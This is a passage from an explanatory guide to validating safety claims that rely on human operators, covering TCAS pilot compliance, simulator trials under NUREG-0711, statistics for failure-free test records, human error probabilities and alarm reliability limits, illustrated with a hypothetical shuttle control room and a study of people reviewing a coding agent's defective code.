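The 90% in Raynaud and Arino's earlier study includes every pilot who reacted, while the 55% in the radar data includes only those who reacted correctly. Adding the weak and excessive responses to the correct ones gives 90% for the radar data as well, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence that pilots had become much worse.

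Despite that agreement, pilots' responses differed greatly between instructions. When TCAS told pilots to climb or descend, about 27% did not respond or went the wrong way, nearly three times the share assumed in the safety study. Most of the other instructions were to level off, typically when pilots were already approaching the altitude where they meant to do so.

The 27% cannot simply replace the 10% in the safety study. The radar data cover all altitudes, they update only every 4 seconds, and small responses are hard to separate from measurement noise. Michalski and Drozdowski also did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft, and others may have followed a controller, as at Überlingen. Training could also be a factor, because according to the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots practised instructions to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude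 only about 30% of the time. The radar results are still a good reason to repeat the safety study with a separate response rate for each kind of instruction.

The effect on safety is harder to establish. In the few close encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski could use, aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically in the four cases where the pilot followed an instruction to descend, and 60 feet apart in the two where the pilot went the wrong way. For one kind of level-off instruction, the pilots who appeared to go the wrong way had the widest gaps, partly because the strict test put many late responders in that group. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL acknowledged the study was "not well placed" to show directly whether safety had suffered.

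The shuttle company can avoid some of this difficulty by logging the same action that its safety case describes. If the claim is that supervisors send a stop command to the correct shuttle within 20 seconds, a log of how quickly they acknowledge the alert will overstate their performance.

### Keeping a register of claimed actions

Evidence about people goes out of date, often without anyone noticing. In its safety case for TCAS, EUROCONTROL warned that pilots' responses were likely to become less consistent over time, and listed its lack of a continuing monitoring programme as a safety issue. IATA has since planned to add measures based on the more lenient test to its flight-data dashboard in 2025, so that participating airlines can monitor their own pilots' responses.

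ONR recommends keeping a register of the actions that a safety case relies on, which it calls an Operator Schedule. The shuttle company's entry for the emergency stop might look like this. The last two rows go beyond ONR's suggestions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | The duty supervisor stops the affected shuttle within 20 seconds of a brake alert |
| Safety function | Stopping a shuttle that has lost its normal brakes |
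| Faults covered | Leaking brake line, failing power supply |
| Equipment needed | Brake alert, camera view, radio link, stop control, emergency brake |
| Procedure and training | Emergency stop procedure, with a refresher every three months |
| Evidence | Trial report, due for review in 12 months |
| Claimed failure rate | 1 in 20 |
| Conditions of the tests | Six shuttles per supervisor, three false brake alerts a day |

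Anyone who proposes a change can then check whether it affects an entry.

| Change | Possible effect | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A software update delays the brake alert by 2 seconds | Less time to respond | Time the alert on a real shuttle and recalculate the share of late stops |
| The doors get a new chime | Supervisors confuse it with the brake alert | Repeat the confusion matrix |
| Engineers make the brake sensor more sensitive | More false alerts | Count them in shadow running, then repeat the trials at the new rate |
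| The company adds a seventh shuttle | Supervisors are busy more often | Repeat the trials at the new workload |
| Supervisors move to longer shifts | More fatigue and fewer handovers | Run unannounced drills late in the shift |

The door chime is the easiest of these to miss because the brake alert itself has not changed. The register should therefore also list alerts that could compete with the brake alert or sound like it.

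A company that updates its software every week does not have to run human trials each time. Many updates will not affect anything in the register, and for others an automatic replay of recorded faults can show that the same alerts still appear at the same moments. The company needs new trials with supervisors when an update changes what they see or hear, how long they have to respond, or how much else they must do.

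Experienced supervisors leave, sensors age and raise more false alerts, and people forget their training, all without anyone proposing a change. The company can set limits on the figures it already logs and repeat its trials when a figure crosses its limit. For example, it might repeat them if the median response to planted brake alerts rises from 8 seconds to 10. If the spread of response times stayed the same, the share of late responses would by then have grown from 3.3% to about 8%.

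## Simulator trials with real operators

Drills can expose a weak procedure, but the shuttle company can stage only a few of them, and it needs a simulator for the worst faults because it cannot let them develop fully on a real road. The most developed method is integrated system validation, which comes from nuclear power and is the last entry in ONR's list. Trained crews use the real procedures to work through staged faults in a simulator of the finished control room. In the United States, NRC staff review such trials with a guide called NUREG-0711, and O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues worked out much of the detail in *Integrated System Validation* (1997).

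No simulator trial can prove a design safe, because crews face only a sample of the possible faults, and only in a simulator. The company therefore has to argue from what happened in the trial to what would happen in the plant, and that argument depends on four kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What a reviewer asks | How a shuttle trial could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | Do the people, equipment and faults resemble the real ones? | The engineers who designed the screens act as supervisors |
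| Performance representation | Do the measures cover what matters for safety? | The company times the stop command but doesn't check which shuttle it went to |
| Test design | Could the way the trial ran explain the result? | The newest supervisors get all the hardest faults |
| Statistical conclusion | Are the results far enough inside the limit, given how much people vary? | Every stop takes between 18 and 20 seconds |

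In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel require the company to assume that performance is unacceptable until the trial shows otherwise. A small or careless trial may find no problems because it had little chance of detecting any. If a design counted as acceptable until a trial proved it bad, companies would benefit from running poor trials.

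### Choosing the operators

Participants should be people who will do the job, in the crews they will work in. O'Hara and colleagues want a sample that varies in characteristics likely to affect performance, such as experience, skill, age and qualifications. They exclude members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen for their good performance. O'Hara and Wachtel also warn against using only volunteers.

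Designers and test pilots make poor substitutes for ordinary operators, even when they try to behave like them. A designer knows where the stop control is and what the alert means, so a screen that would confuse an operator doesn't confuse them. A test pilot has practised handling faults far more than most airline pilots. Both are convenient because they are available at short notice and need little training.

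Simulator trials with ordinary operators are expensive. The operators need the same training they would get before starting work, and it must continue until their performance stops improving, but they must not practise the trial scenarios. Other staff also have to cover their shifts. If two of a shuttle company's five supervisors helped to design the screens, only three are left for the trial, and the company may have to train new recruits. Training five recruits for three weeks each costs 15 weeks of wages before the first simulated fault.

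### Sampling the scenarios

A company cannot test every fault in every situation, so it has to choose a sample that gives some basis for predicting the rest. The nuclear method varies the state of the plant, the tasks people must do, and the circumstances that make those tasks harder. Plant states range from normal start-up to accidents worse than the plant's designers planned for, and include display failures. Some tasks follow a procedure, while others require the crew to diagnose a problem from contradictory evidence. The circumstances include fatigue, noise, and a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period.

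One scenario can combine several of these. For example, the power supply on shuttle four might fail at four in the morning, after two hours without an alert, while its camera image is frozen. In another scenario, a brake line might leak on a busy afternoon, just after a different shuttle has stopped itself.

Choosing scenarios for convenience can easily bias the sample. O'Hara and colleagues warn against using too many scenarios that are easy to run, follow a familiar pattern, or can only end well. The shuttle company's engineers may be able to simulate a sudden loss of brake pressure in an afternoon but need a month to simulate a brake that weakens slowly. If they leave out the slow fault, the trial cannot support a claim that covers it.

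For a change to an existing control room, NUREG-0711 focuses the sample on the tasks that the change affects. It also calls for checking whether old habits interfere with using the new design. If an update moves the stop control to the other side of the screen, experienced supervisors, unlike new ones, may reach for its old position.

### A simulator that is slow where the real system is slow

A simulator can look exactly like the control room and still behave differently. O'Hara and colleagues therefore consider whether all the equipment is present, whether it looks and works like the real equipment, whether the data are complete, accurate and correctly timed, and whether the room's light, noise and temperature are realistic.

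The simulator should include even controls that no scenario needs, because supervisors can open the wrong screen or lose time searching for the right one. It should also reproduce the real system's delays. If a stop command takes two seconds to reach a real shuttle, it should take two seconds in the simulator, so that supervisors experience the same wait for confirmation and the same temptation to press again. Before the trial, engineers should check the simulator against the design and record any differences.

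Tasks outside the control room may need less realistic simulation. If a technician only has to turn a key at a simple panel, the task may need no simulator at all, and the company can estimate how long it takes from a task analysis. But the company then has to include that time in the scenario, instead of letting the simulated technician report success at once.

### Measures that decide and measures that explain

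According to *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation* (Braarud, Svengren and colleagues, 2018), NUREG-0711 distinguishes pass/fail measures, which determine whether the design is acceptable, from diagnostic measures, which help to explain how people performed. The shuttle company might divide its measures the same way.

| Measure | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The correct shuttle receives the stop command within 20 seconds | Pass/fail | The recovery claim says so |
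| No other shuttle receives a stop command | Pass/fail | A needless hard stop can injure passengers |
| Time until the supervisor looks at the alert | Diagnostic | Shows whether a late stop began with late noticing |
| Number of screens opened before the stop | Diagnostic | Shows whether the supervisor had to search |
| Workload rating | Diagnostic | Shows how much effort a successful stop required |

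Diagnostic measures are useful even when every crew passes, since a high workload rating can show that a crew had little spare capacity. A company can also make a measure such as workload pass/fail by setting a limit for it. It should decide before the trial whether to do so, or it will be free to treat every bad result as merely diagnostic.

### Confident and wrong

Relying on people's own accounts of how well they did is dangerous, although asking them is much easier than checking. Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of failed AI agent runs came up earlier, cite an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident while missing defects.

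In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), each participant completed six short Python programming tasks with an agent that wrote code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements.

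The operators fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5, so a company that accepted every solution its operator was confident about would have accepted about four-fifths of the defective ones. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not. They then saw their results, but the averages in the second round were still close, at 4.22 and 3.94.

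In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required checks, but often what they did could not have revealed the defect.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

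In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Someone who had run several irrelevant tests could still feel they had been careful.

Other self-ratings were slightly more useful. Participants rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they did not. But the ratings mainly reflected how one person's thoroughness varied between tasks, and people who generally rated themselves higher were not necessarily more thorough. Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time presumably went on repairing it.

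The 39% success rate is not a good estimate for professional reviewers. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers, and one said that the tasks felt low-stakes. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different figure. Experienced reviewers might judge their own work better, but a company would have to compare their confidence with measured performance before using it as evidence, and could then use the measurements instead.

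### Setting the criteria before the trial

O'Hara and Wachtel describe four ways to decide what counts as good enough, and expect a trial to combine them because none suits every measure.

| Basis for the criterion | Shuttle example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement from engineering analysis | The stop command goes out within 20 seconds | Hard to derive for workload |
| A benchmark system already accepted | No more late stops than with the old control-room software | The old and new tasks may differ |
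| Norms from many earlier evaluations | A workload score no higher than usual for control-room work | Usual scores may not be safe |
| Expert judgement | Experienced observers rate the response as acceptable | Observers may disagree, or share the designers' assumptions |

A benchmark is useful for judging workload because nobody knows how much is too much, but Braarud and colleagues point out that automation may have changed the task. If operators used to test valves by hand and now press a button to start an automatic test, a lower workload score is weak evidence that the new system is good enough. The company also has to decide how much worse than the benchmark would be unacceptable.

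As with the rehearsal drills, the company should write its pass criteria and its rules for invalid runs beforehand. Those rules have to apply to successes as well as failures. If the company discards a late stop because the simulator froze, it also has to discard a successful stop in which a similar freeze gave the supervisor extra time to think.

### What happens after a failure

NUREG-0711 calls a failure to meet a performance criterion a human engineering discrepancy. The company has to evaluate the discrepancy, decide whether it needs correcting, design a solution and verify that the solution is in place. O'Hara and colleagues expect the company to correct every design deficiency, or to justify leaving it and deal with it another way.

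A discrepancy can come from the screens, the procedures or the training, and the cause affects what to test again. If a supervisor stops the wrong shuttle because two buttons are close together, the company might move the buttons. It then has to repeat the scenarios that use those buttons, including some that went well, because the new layout may cause a different mistake. Correcting a spelling mistake on a rarely used screen probably requires only an inspection.

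The supervisors who failed now know the fault and have heard about the correction, so retesting them on the same scenario wouldn't be fair. The company needs to test different people, or at least use a new version of the scenario.

The company also has to report the failed trial along with the retest. In the earlier example of 12 drills, supervisors who failed twice as often as the company claims still had a 28% chance of passing. If the company runs the trial up to three times, makes only ineffective changes between attempts, and reports only the pass, that chance rises to 63%.

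### Crews who know that something will happen

People in a simulator expect a fault, which is one reason response times in trials are shorter than in real operation. O'Hara and colleagues consider this a limitation that good procedures can reduce but not remove. Crews in a simulator also have less reason to hesitate, because nobody loses money if the plant shuts down needlessly. Being observed can bias results in the opposite direction, because people who know they are being watched may avoid a risk they would take at work.

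The coding experiment provides some evidence that recent experience affects how often people fix silent defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the second figure comes from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. However, one participant described checking more carefully in the second round, after suspecting that the questions contained a trap.

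A trial can make supervisors less likely to expect faults by making faults rare and mixing them with ordinary work and false alerts. This takes more simulator time. At one brake fault every ten minutes, the shuttle company can stage 100 in about 17 hours. At one in each four-hour session, it needs 400 hours, or 80 for each of its five supervisors. It could save time by running most trials at the faster rate and fewer at the slower one, then comparing the two to estimate how much expecting a fault improves performance.

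Long sessions are also needed to study boredom, because it has no time to develop in a 20-minute scenario. Mackworth's observers were already missing more signals after half an hour, so an hour or two of quiet before each fault would capture some of the decline without the company having to simulate a whole shift. Testing fatigue at the end of a night shift, however, means running the simulator at night with people who have actually been working.

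Crews also talk to one another, so if the Monday crew mentions a frozen camera, the Tuesday crew will look for one. Experimenters can easily ask crews to keep the scenarios secret, but this is hard to enforce. It is better to prepare several versions of each fault, varying the shuttle, the time and the routine work around it. However, somebody has to write and check each version, and if one is harder than the others, the results are no longer directly comparable.

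The order of the scenarios also needs planning, because crews learn and tire during a trial. With three crews and three faults, the company could use a Latin square, in which each crew faces every fault once and each fault appears once in each position in the order.

| Crew | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leaking brake line | Power-supply failure | Frozen camera |
| B | Power-supply failure | Frozen camera | Leaking brake line |
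| C | Frozen camera | Leaking brake line | Power-supply failure |

Each fault comes first, second and third exactly once, so no fault always gets the freshest crew. Crews can still tell each other what they have seen. If later crews are much faster on the same fault, the company should suspect that earlier crews told them about it, though with three crews the difference could easily be chance.

The people running the trial can also give away the fault. A trainer who plays the technician on the telephone may sound worried before anything has gone wrong. O'Hara and colleagues recommend scripted answers and, where possible, a double-blind procedure, in which neither the participants nor the people testing them know what result to expect. Double-blinding is difficult in a control room because an observer usually has to know the scenario to judge the response.

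### One crew and a new turbine control system

Braarud and colleagues' validation at an American nuclear plant shows how these rules work on a limited budget. The plant was replacing the ageing analogue control system for its main turbine with a digital one, which regulates steam flow by moving the valves. Because this was not a safety system, the plant did not have to do a full validation, but it chose to follow NUREG-0711 in a reduced form.

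Two specialists from Norway's Institute for Energy Technology led the work and made the final decisions. They had played no part in the earlier design and testing. A larger team from the plant's owner and Idaho National Laboratory, along with an independent consultant, supplied knowledge of the plant and helped develop the scenarios and measures.

The crew consisted of two control-room supervisors and two reactor operators, although another part of the report lists five participants. All had taken the plant's course on the new system. Over about two days, they worked through 11 scenarios in the plant's training simulator. The tasks included warming the turbine, bringing it up to speed, testing valves and responding to failed pressure controls. The study team kept the scenarios short and skipped the phases of start-up that didn't involve the new system. This let observers concentrate on the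 relevant tasks but also removed the quiet periods in which boredom might have appeared.

Five expert observers watched the crew. The team had set thresholds for flagging a possible discrepancy, except in the interviews and observers' notes.

| Measure | What flagged a possible discrepancy |
|---|---|
| Observers' ratings of how well the crew met each goal, from 1 (worst) to 6 | 2 or lower on a top-priority item, or an average of 3 or lower across such items |
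| Operators' ratings of their workload and awareness of the situation | A rating in the worst quarter of the scale |
| Interviews and observers' notes | Agreement, or a majority, among the observers |

The team then sorted the discrepancies into three priorities. Priority 1 discrepancies affected, or could affect, safety or the plant's ability to keep running, and the plant would have to resolve them. Priority 2 discrepancies could affect how the plant operated or how well the operators performed, and priority 3 covered everything else.

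The team found no priority 1 discrepancies but many priority 2 discrepancies. Operators could too easily issue a command by accidentally double-clicking the trackpad. A button that stops the turbine by closing all the valves was greyed out. The procedures referred to screens by number while the system used names, so operators had trouble finding the right screen at first. Alarms cleared by themselves after an overspeed test, which confused the crew. The operators liked several things about the new system, especially the automated valve tests and having all the information for the overspeed test on the new screens.

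Braarud and colleagues concluded that the crew could clearly achieve its goals with sufficient awareness of the situation. They saw no human-factors reason to stop the project, provided that the plant dealt satisfactorily with the priority 2 discrepancies.

The individual problems are convincing even though they come from one crew, because any crew would have found the same button greyed out. The priorities are more debatable. The team wrote that the button, which stops the turbine, was particularly important and should always be available. Yet they gave its absence priority 2, which implies no potential consequences for safety or for running the plant. A reviewer should ask why they chose that rating.

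The general conclusion has weaker support. The report describes the discrepancies but gives no figures for the crew's ratings or workload, so a reader can't tell how much margin there was. The simulator could not yet produce some malfunctions, so the team relied mainly on interviews and observations, which had no fixed thresholds. It also failed to sound some of the new system's priority alarms, so the trial provides little evidence about whether operators would notice them. The crew improved markedly over the two days, which is a good sign that operators can learn the system but also means that they had not reached steady performance before the trial began.

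Testing one crew also provides almost no evidence of how crews differ. Braarud and colleagues tried to address this by splitting the crew into two smaller teams and repeating two scenarios with each. That shows some variation between people, but the two teams still shared the same colleagues and habits. The researchers admitted that four participants were not ideal and considered them the minimum for a limited system with no safety role. A trial of the shuttles' emergency stop would need considerably more participants.

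### Three or four crews, and validation in stages

In February 2015 the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, brought specialists together to discuss how to validate control rooms. Boring and Lau, who took part, report in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms* (2015) that one overriding theme was the need for "reasonable confidence" in both the design and the validation. They add that NUREG-0711 is flexible but gives no conclusive criteria for accepting a design.

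The practical reasons for using only three or four crews fit that standard. A plant has few crews to spare, each needs training, and simulator time is expensive. Each crew can also work through many scenarios, and the first few crews to encounter a design problem often reveal it. The table gives the chance that at least one crew in the trial reveals a problem, assuming the plant picks crews at random and every crew prone to the problem shows it.

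| Share of all crews prone to the problem | 1 crew | 3 crews | 4 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| 1 in 4 | 25% | 58% | 68% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 27% | 34% |

Using three crews instead of one greatly improves the chance of finding common problems, while a fourth adds less. Even four crews will probably miss a problem that affects one crew in ten. Three or four crews are therefore reasonable for finding common design faults, but far too few to support a failure rate such as 1 in 20 unless each crew responds to many demands.

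Boring and Lau argue for evaluating throughout the design process instead of in one large trial at the end. By then, the company has bought the equipment and has a strong incentive to explain problems away. A single final trial also suits new plants better than old ones, which often replace their control rooms piece by piece and may never reach a finished state. In their approach, specialists check early designs against standards, operators try out prototypes, and a safety case combines the evidence. The turbine project had used expert reviews and trials with operators before its final validation.

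For the shuttles, the company could test the alert sounds before it builds the control room, then test competing alerts on a partial simulator, and finally run the whole system with trained supervisors. Early results can count in the safety case if the company shows that the part it tested has not changed. They can't replace the final trial, because a sound that people recognise easily in an early test may be hard to hear when the passenger intercom is on.

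Testing in stages also uses up participants. If people from earlier evaluations can't take part in the final validation, a plant with six crews that uses two in each of two early stages has only two left. The company can use trainers or retired operators in the early stages, where the aim is to find obvious problems, and save its working crews for the final validation.

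## Judging whether the evidence supports the claim

Suppose the shuttle company stages 59 brake faults, and its supervisors stop the right shuttle in time for each one. Their success rate in the test is 100%, but supervisors who occasionally fail will sometimes get through 59 faults without a failure, so a reviewer has to work out how likely that is.

### What a clean record proves

If supervisors fail on a proportion p of demands, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next, their chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company claims that p is at most 1 in 20. Supervisors who fail exactly that often have a 0.95ⁿ chance of a clean record, and worse supervisors have a smaller chance. To support the claim at 95% confidence, the company needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

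n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 20 requires ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4, or 59 trials without a failure. For a claim of 1 in 100, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 trials. As a rule of thumb, when no failures occur, the highest failure rate consistent with the results is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

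The 95% means that supervisors who fall short of the claim would pass such a test at most one time in 20, which is different from a 95% probability that the claim is true.

Good supervisors can easily fail the test too. Those who fail on 1 demand in 50 have a 30% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, and those who fail on 1 in 100 have a 55% chance. The company can allow for one failure by planning 93 trials, but it has to decide this before it starts. If it plans 59 trials and adds 34 more only after a supervisor fails, supervisors who fail on 1 demand in 20 will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

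Waiting for real faults is not a practical alternative. At two a year, the company would need about 30 years to collect 59.

### Testing the same people repeatedly

A company usually tests each person several times, so its trials are not independent. Someone who has handled four brake faults well will probably handle the fifth well, so the fifth trial adds less information than a trial with somebody new.

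The correlation r measures how alike trials with the same person are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than trials with different people, and 1 when each person either always succeeds or always fails. A common correction divides the total number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials per person.

Suppose 12 people complete 5 trials each without a failure, and r, the correlation between trials by the same person, is 0.3. The 60 trials are divided by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so they carry as much information as about 27 independent trials. The highest failure rate that fits the record rises from about 5% to about 10%, which is twice what the company claims.

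However many trials they do, 12 people can never provide the equivalent of more than 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 independent trials. Adding people is more effective than adding trials, and 26 people with 5 trials each would provide the equivalent of the 59 that the company needs. The correction is approximate. The company also can't estimate r from a trial with no failures, because nobody did worse than anybody else, so it has to take r from other evidence, such as an earlier trial in which some people failed.

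The shuttle company has only five supervisors. If its claim covers just those five, it can test each of them 12 times and count all 60 trials, but it then needs new evidence whenever it hires another supervisor. If the claim also covers future recruits, and r is still 0.3, the results from five people are equivalent to fewer than 17 independent trials, however many times each is tested.

### Adding up the shuttle results

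The company's separate tests of three premises produced these results:

| Premise | Result | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Median response of 8 seconds, with 20 available | 3.3% |
| Distinct alerts | Supervisors recognised the brake alert 196 times in 200 | 2% |
| Correct understanding of the mode | Supervisors understood what the shuttle was doing 198 times in 200 | 1% |

The failures already add up to 6.3%, more than the 5% the company claims, even though each result looks respectable on its own, especially if a different specialist reports each one.

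The response times also came from supervisors who had nothing else to do, whereas supervisors in service are busy 60% of the time. Suppose that being busy raises the median response from 8 seconds to 11 and leaves the spread unchanged. The natural logarithm of 20/11 is 0.598, which puts the deadline 1.2 standard deviations above the median, and about 11.6% of responses are late. Across free and busy periods, the share of late responses is:

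0.4 × 3.3% + 0.6 × 11.6% = 8.3%

This estimate replaces the round failure rates of 2% and 10% assumed earlier for free and busy supervisors. Adding 2% for confused alerts and 1% for a misread mode gives a total failure rate of up to 11.3%, more than twice what the company claims.

The total could be lower because a supervisor who mistakes the brake alert for a door alert may also respond late, so some faults may have been counted twice. Even if every confused supervisor were also late, 8.3% of faults would still go unrecovered. With two faults a year, the company should expect an unrecovered one every four to six years, instead of every ten as it claims.

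The calculation also leaves out failures caused by competing alerts, or by brakes that weaken so slowly that the alert comes too late. It assumes that busy supervisors confuse alerts and misread modes no more often than those who are not busy, which is probably too optimistic.

The specialists may all have done sound work, but they tested each premise under conditions where the others were easy to meet. The company can correct for this by staging whole faults during ordinary work and counting how many the supervisors recover from.

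### Which change would help most

The same arithmetic can compare possible improvements.

| Change | Late responses | Confused alerts | Misread mode | Total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2% | 1% | 11.3% |
| A banner that nobody misreads | 8.3% | 2% | 0% | 10.3% |
| A brake alert that nobody confuses | 8.3% | 0% | 1% | 9.3% |
| A spoken alert that saves 2 seconds | 3.6% | 2% | 1% | 6.6% |
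| A colleague who takes all routine requests | 3.3% | 2% | 1% | 6.3% |
| Slower driving, so that 30 seconds are available | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | 4.5% |

The banner and the new sound are probably the cheapest changes, but they don't solve the main problem, that busy supervisors run out of time. Slower driving brings the total below 5%, but the margin is small given how few errors the 2% and 1% figures are based on.

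An automatic stop would help much more. Suppose the company installs the independent sensor check described earlier and lets the checked signal apply the emergency brake. The check misses 1% of real faults, and the automatic stop itself fails on another 0.1%, so about 1.1% of faults go unrecovered. The shuttles would also make about 11 needless hard stops a year, compared with about 110 when supervisors judge the alerts. The company would first have to show that the sensor check performs this well, but it can test a sensor thousands of times to find out.

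### Human error probabilities

A human error probability is the chance that a person fails at a given action on a single occasion when it is needed. The shuttle company can measure this probability because it can stage a brake fault in minutes, but a nuclear plant often has to estimate it. An analyst might take a typical figure for similar tasks from a database and adjust it for factors such as stress, training and the design of the controls.

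ONR expects the analyst to study the task before choosing a number. If the number comes from a database, the analyst has to show that the people whose performance it reflects worked in sufficiently similar conditions. A second analyst should be able to repeat the calculation and get a similar result.

ONR is also wary of time-response curves, which turn the time available directly into a probability of failure. Companies sometimes use them to justify skipping detailed task analysis, and ONR notes that such curves have proved invalid in at least two cases. The shuttle company's 8.3% comes from such a curve, so the company still has to check it in trials.

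Human error probabilities are easiest to misuse when a safety case relies on several people in turn. Suppose a supervisor, a shift manager and a roadside technician could each stop a shuttle, and each fails on 1 demand in 100. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in a million chance that all three fail, which is correct only if their failures are independent.

Many analysts adjust for dependence using the five levels in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), published in 1983. At the moderate level, someone who normally fails with probability p fails with probability (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 if the person before them has failed. The table applies each level to the three people.

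| Dependence | Chance that the next person fails after a failure | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 28,000 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 4,400 |
| High | 50.5% | 1 in 390 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The result depends far more on the level of dependence chosen for the three people than on how reliable each person is. The analyst should therefore justify the chosen level, for instance by checking whether they use the same screen, work close together or respond to the same alert.

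ONR distinguishes this direct dependence, in which one failure makes the next more likely, from indirect dependence, in which a shared background condition affects everyone. A tired, understaffed team may perform every task worse, even if its members never rely on one another. Analysts allow for indirect dependence by setting a limit below which the combined probability may not fall. The limit also allows for errors that nobody thought of, whose probability could easily exceed a very small calculated figure. ONR does not want companies to use this limit in place of an analysis of direct dependence.

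ONR advises inspectors to look more closely if a single or combined human error probability is below 1 in 100,000. They may check whether an engineered measure should replace the human action, and whether the company has examined dependence across the whole sequence of events. In the table, only the assumption of complete independence gives a figure that low. The company could not confirm such a figure by testing either, because it would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

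### Older methods and computer screens

Many methods for estimating human error probabilities date from when operators used dials, switches and printed procedures. ONR commissioned the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash to examine how safety cases should deal with computer screens. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), the resulting report, says that older methods "can perform poorly" when people work through computers. That finding comes from research for ONR's predecessor about a decade earlier, not from a new test of the methods.

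Operators using screens can make errors that they would not make with a wall of dials. They can open the wrong page, forget a value after leaving the page that showed it, or miss a change elsewhere in the plant while looking at one part of it. Analysts need methods that identify these errors in thinking and searching as well as physical slips. Frazer Nash found several such methods in development, but none could yet fully identify and quantify the errors.

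In one experiment in the review, Wu and colleagues compared a traditional display of a reactor's cooling system with one organised around what operators were trying to achieve. Operators diagnosed faults about equally accurately with both, but made about a tenth as many false diagnoses with the new display. An analyst who used the same standard figure for "reading a display" in both cases would have missed this effect of screen design.

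The consultants concluded that a safety case should rely more on showing how the designers looked for and removed errors. They acknowledged that their literature search was brief and that their preconceptions may have influenced it. Their conclusion is still sensible for the shuttles, because nobody would have predicted from an old database that the camera view could open over the stop control.

### How much credit an alarm can earn

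Industry guidance for process plants also guards against optimistic estimates by limiting the reliability a plant can claim for an operator's response to an alarm. EEMUA 191, the alarm guide described earlier, divides these claims into bands, and the failure rate in each band covers the alarm equipment as well as the person.

| Claimed failure rate | What EEMUA 191 expects |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or higher | The alarm may run on the ordinary control system |
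| Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | Separate alarm equipment that meets safety standards, an obvious alarm, and a trained operator with a simple, clear response |
| Lower than 1 in 100 | The company should not make the claim |

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, sets a similar limit. A company may not claim that a protective measure running on the ordinary control system, including an alarm the system generates, reduces risk by more than a factor of 10.

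A reviewer can use these rules for comparison, although they don't apply to buses. The shuttle company's claim of 1 in 20 falls in the middle band, so a process plant making the same claim would need separate alarm equipment built to safety standards. If the shuttles' brake alert runs on the same software as the door alerts and passenger calls, a process plant with the same setup could claim no better than 1 in 10. The estimate of 11.3%, or about 1 in 9, is too high to support even a claim of 1 in 10.

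The limits cap the operator reliability a company can claim, and the company still needs evidence for any claim within them. They are round numbers that depend on judgement. A company whose operators have an unusually simple task and hundreds of successful trials might reasonably object that the limits understate their reliability. The usual reply is that trials cannot include every condition an operator will meet, and that a plant needing a failure rate below 1 in 100 should probably use an automatic system.

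### What counts as "reasonable confidence"?

A nuclear plant that tests three or four crews cannot get 59 independent trials. Specialists therefore disagree about how to reach the "reasonable confidence" discussed at the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2015 workshop. The organisers asked participants whether inferential statistics, which are used to draw conclusions about a population from a sample, are meaningful in control-room validation, and what could replace them. The agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) collects papers participants wrote for the meeting.

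In one of them, Pedro Trueba Alonso of the Spanish engineering company Tecnatom argues from practical experience that a method that ignores the schedule is "out of touch with reality". Like Boring and Lau, he wants earlier, partial tests to settle the details, because by the final validation time is short and major changes are very expensive. In the final validation, trained observers who know what should happen record each crew's actions and judge its performance.

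Supporters of expert judgement can also point out that a confidence limit describes situations like those in the sample, and that engineers choose the scenarios deliberately rather than at random from everything that could happen. An experienced observer may also notice that a crew succeeded only by luck, which a count of successes would not show.

The case for statistics is that other people can check them. If a panel says only that it is reasonably confident, a reviewer can't tell how many failures would have changed its mind. The panel can reduce this problem by setting criteria before the trial, having members record their judgements separately, and publishing any disagreement. But these steps still give it no basis for claiming a failure rate of 1 in 20.

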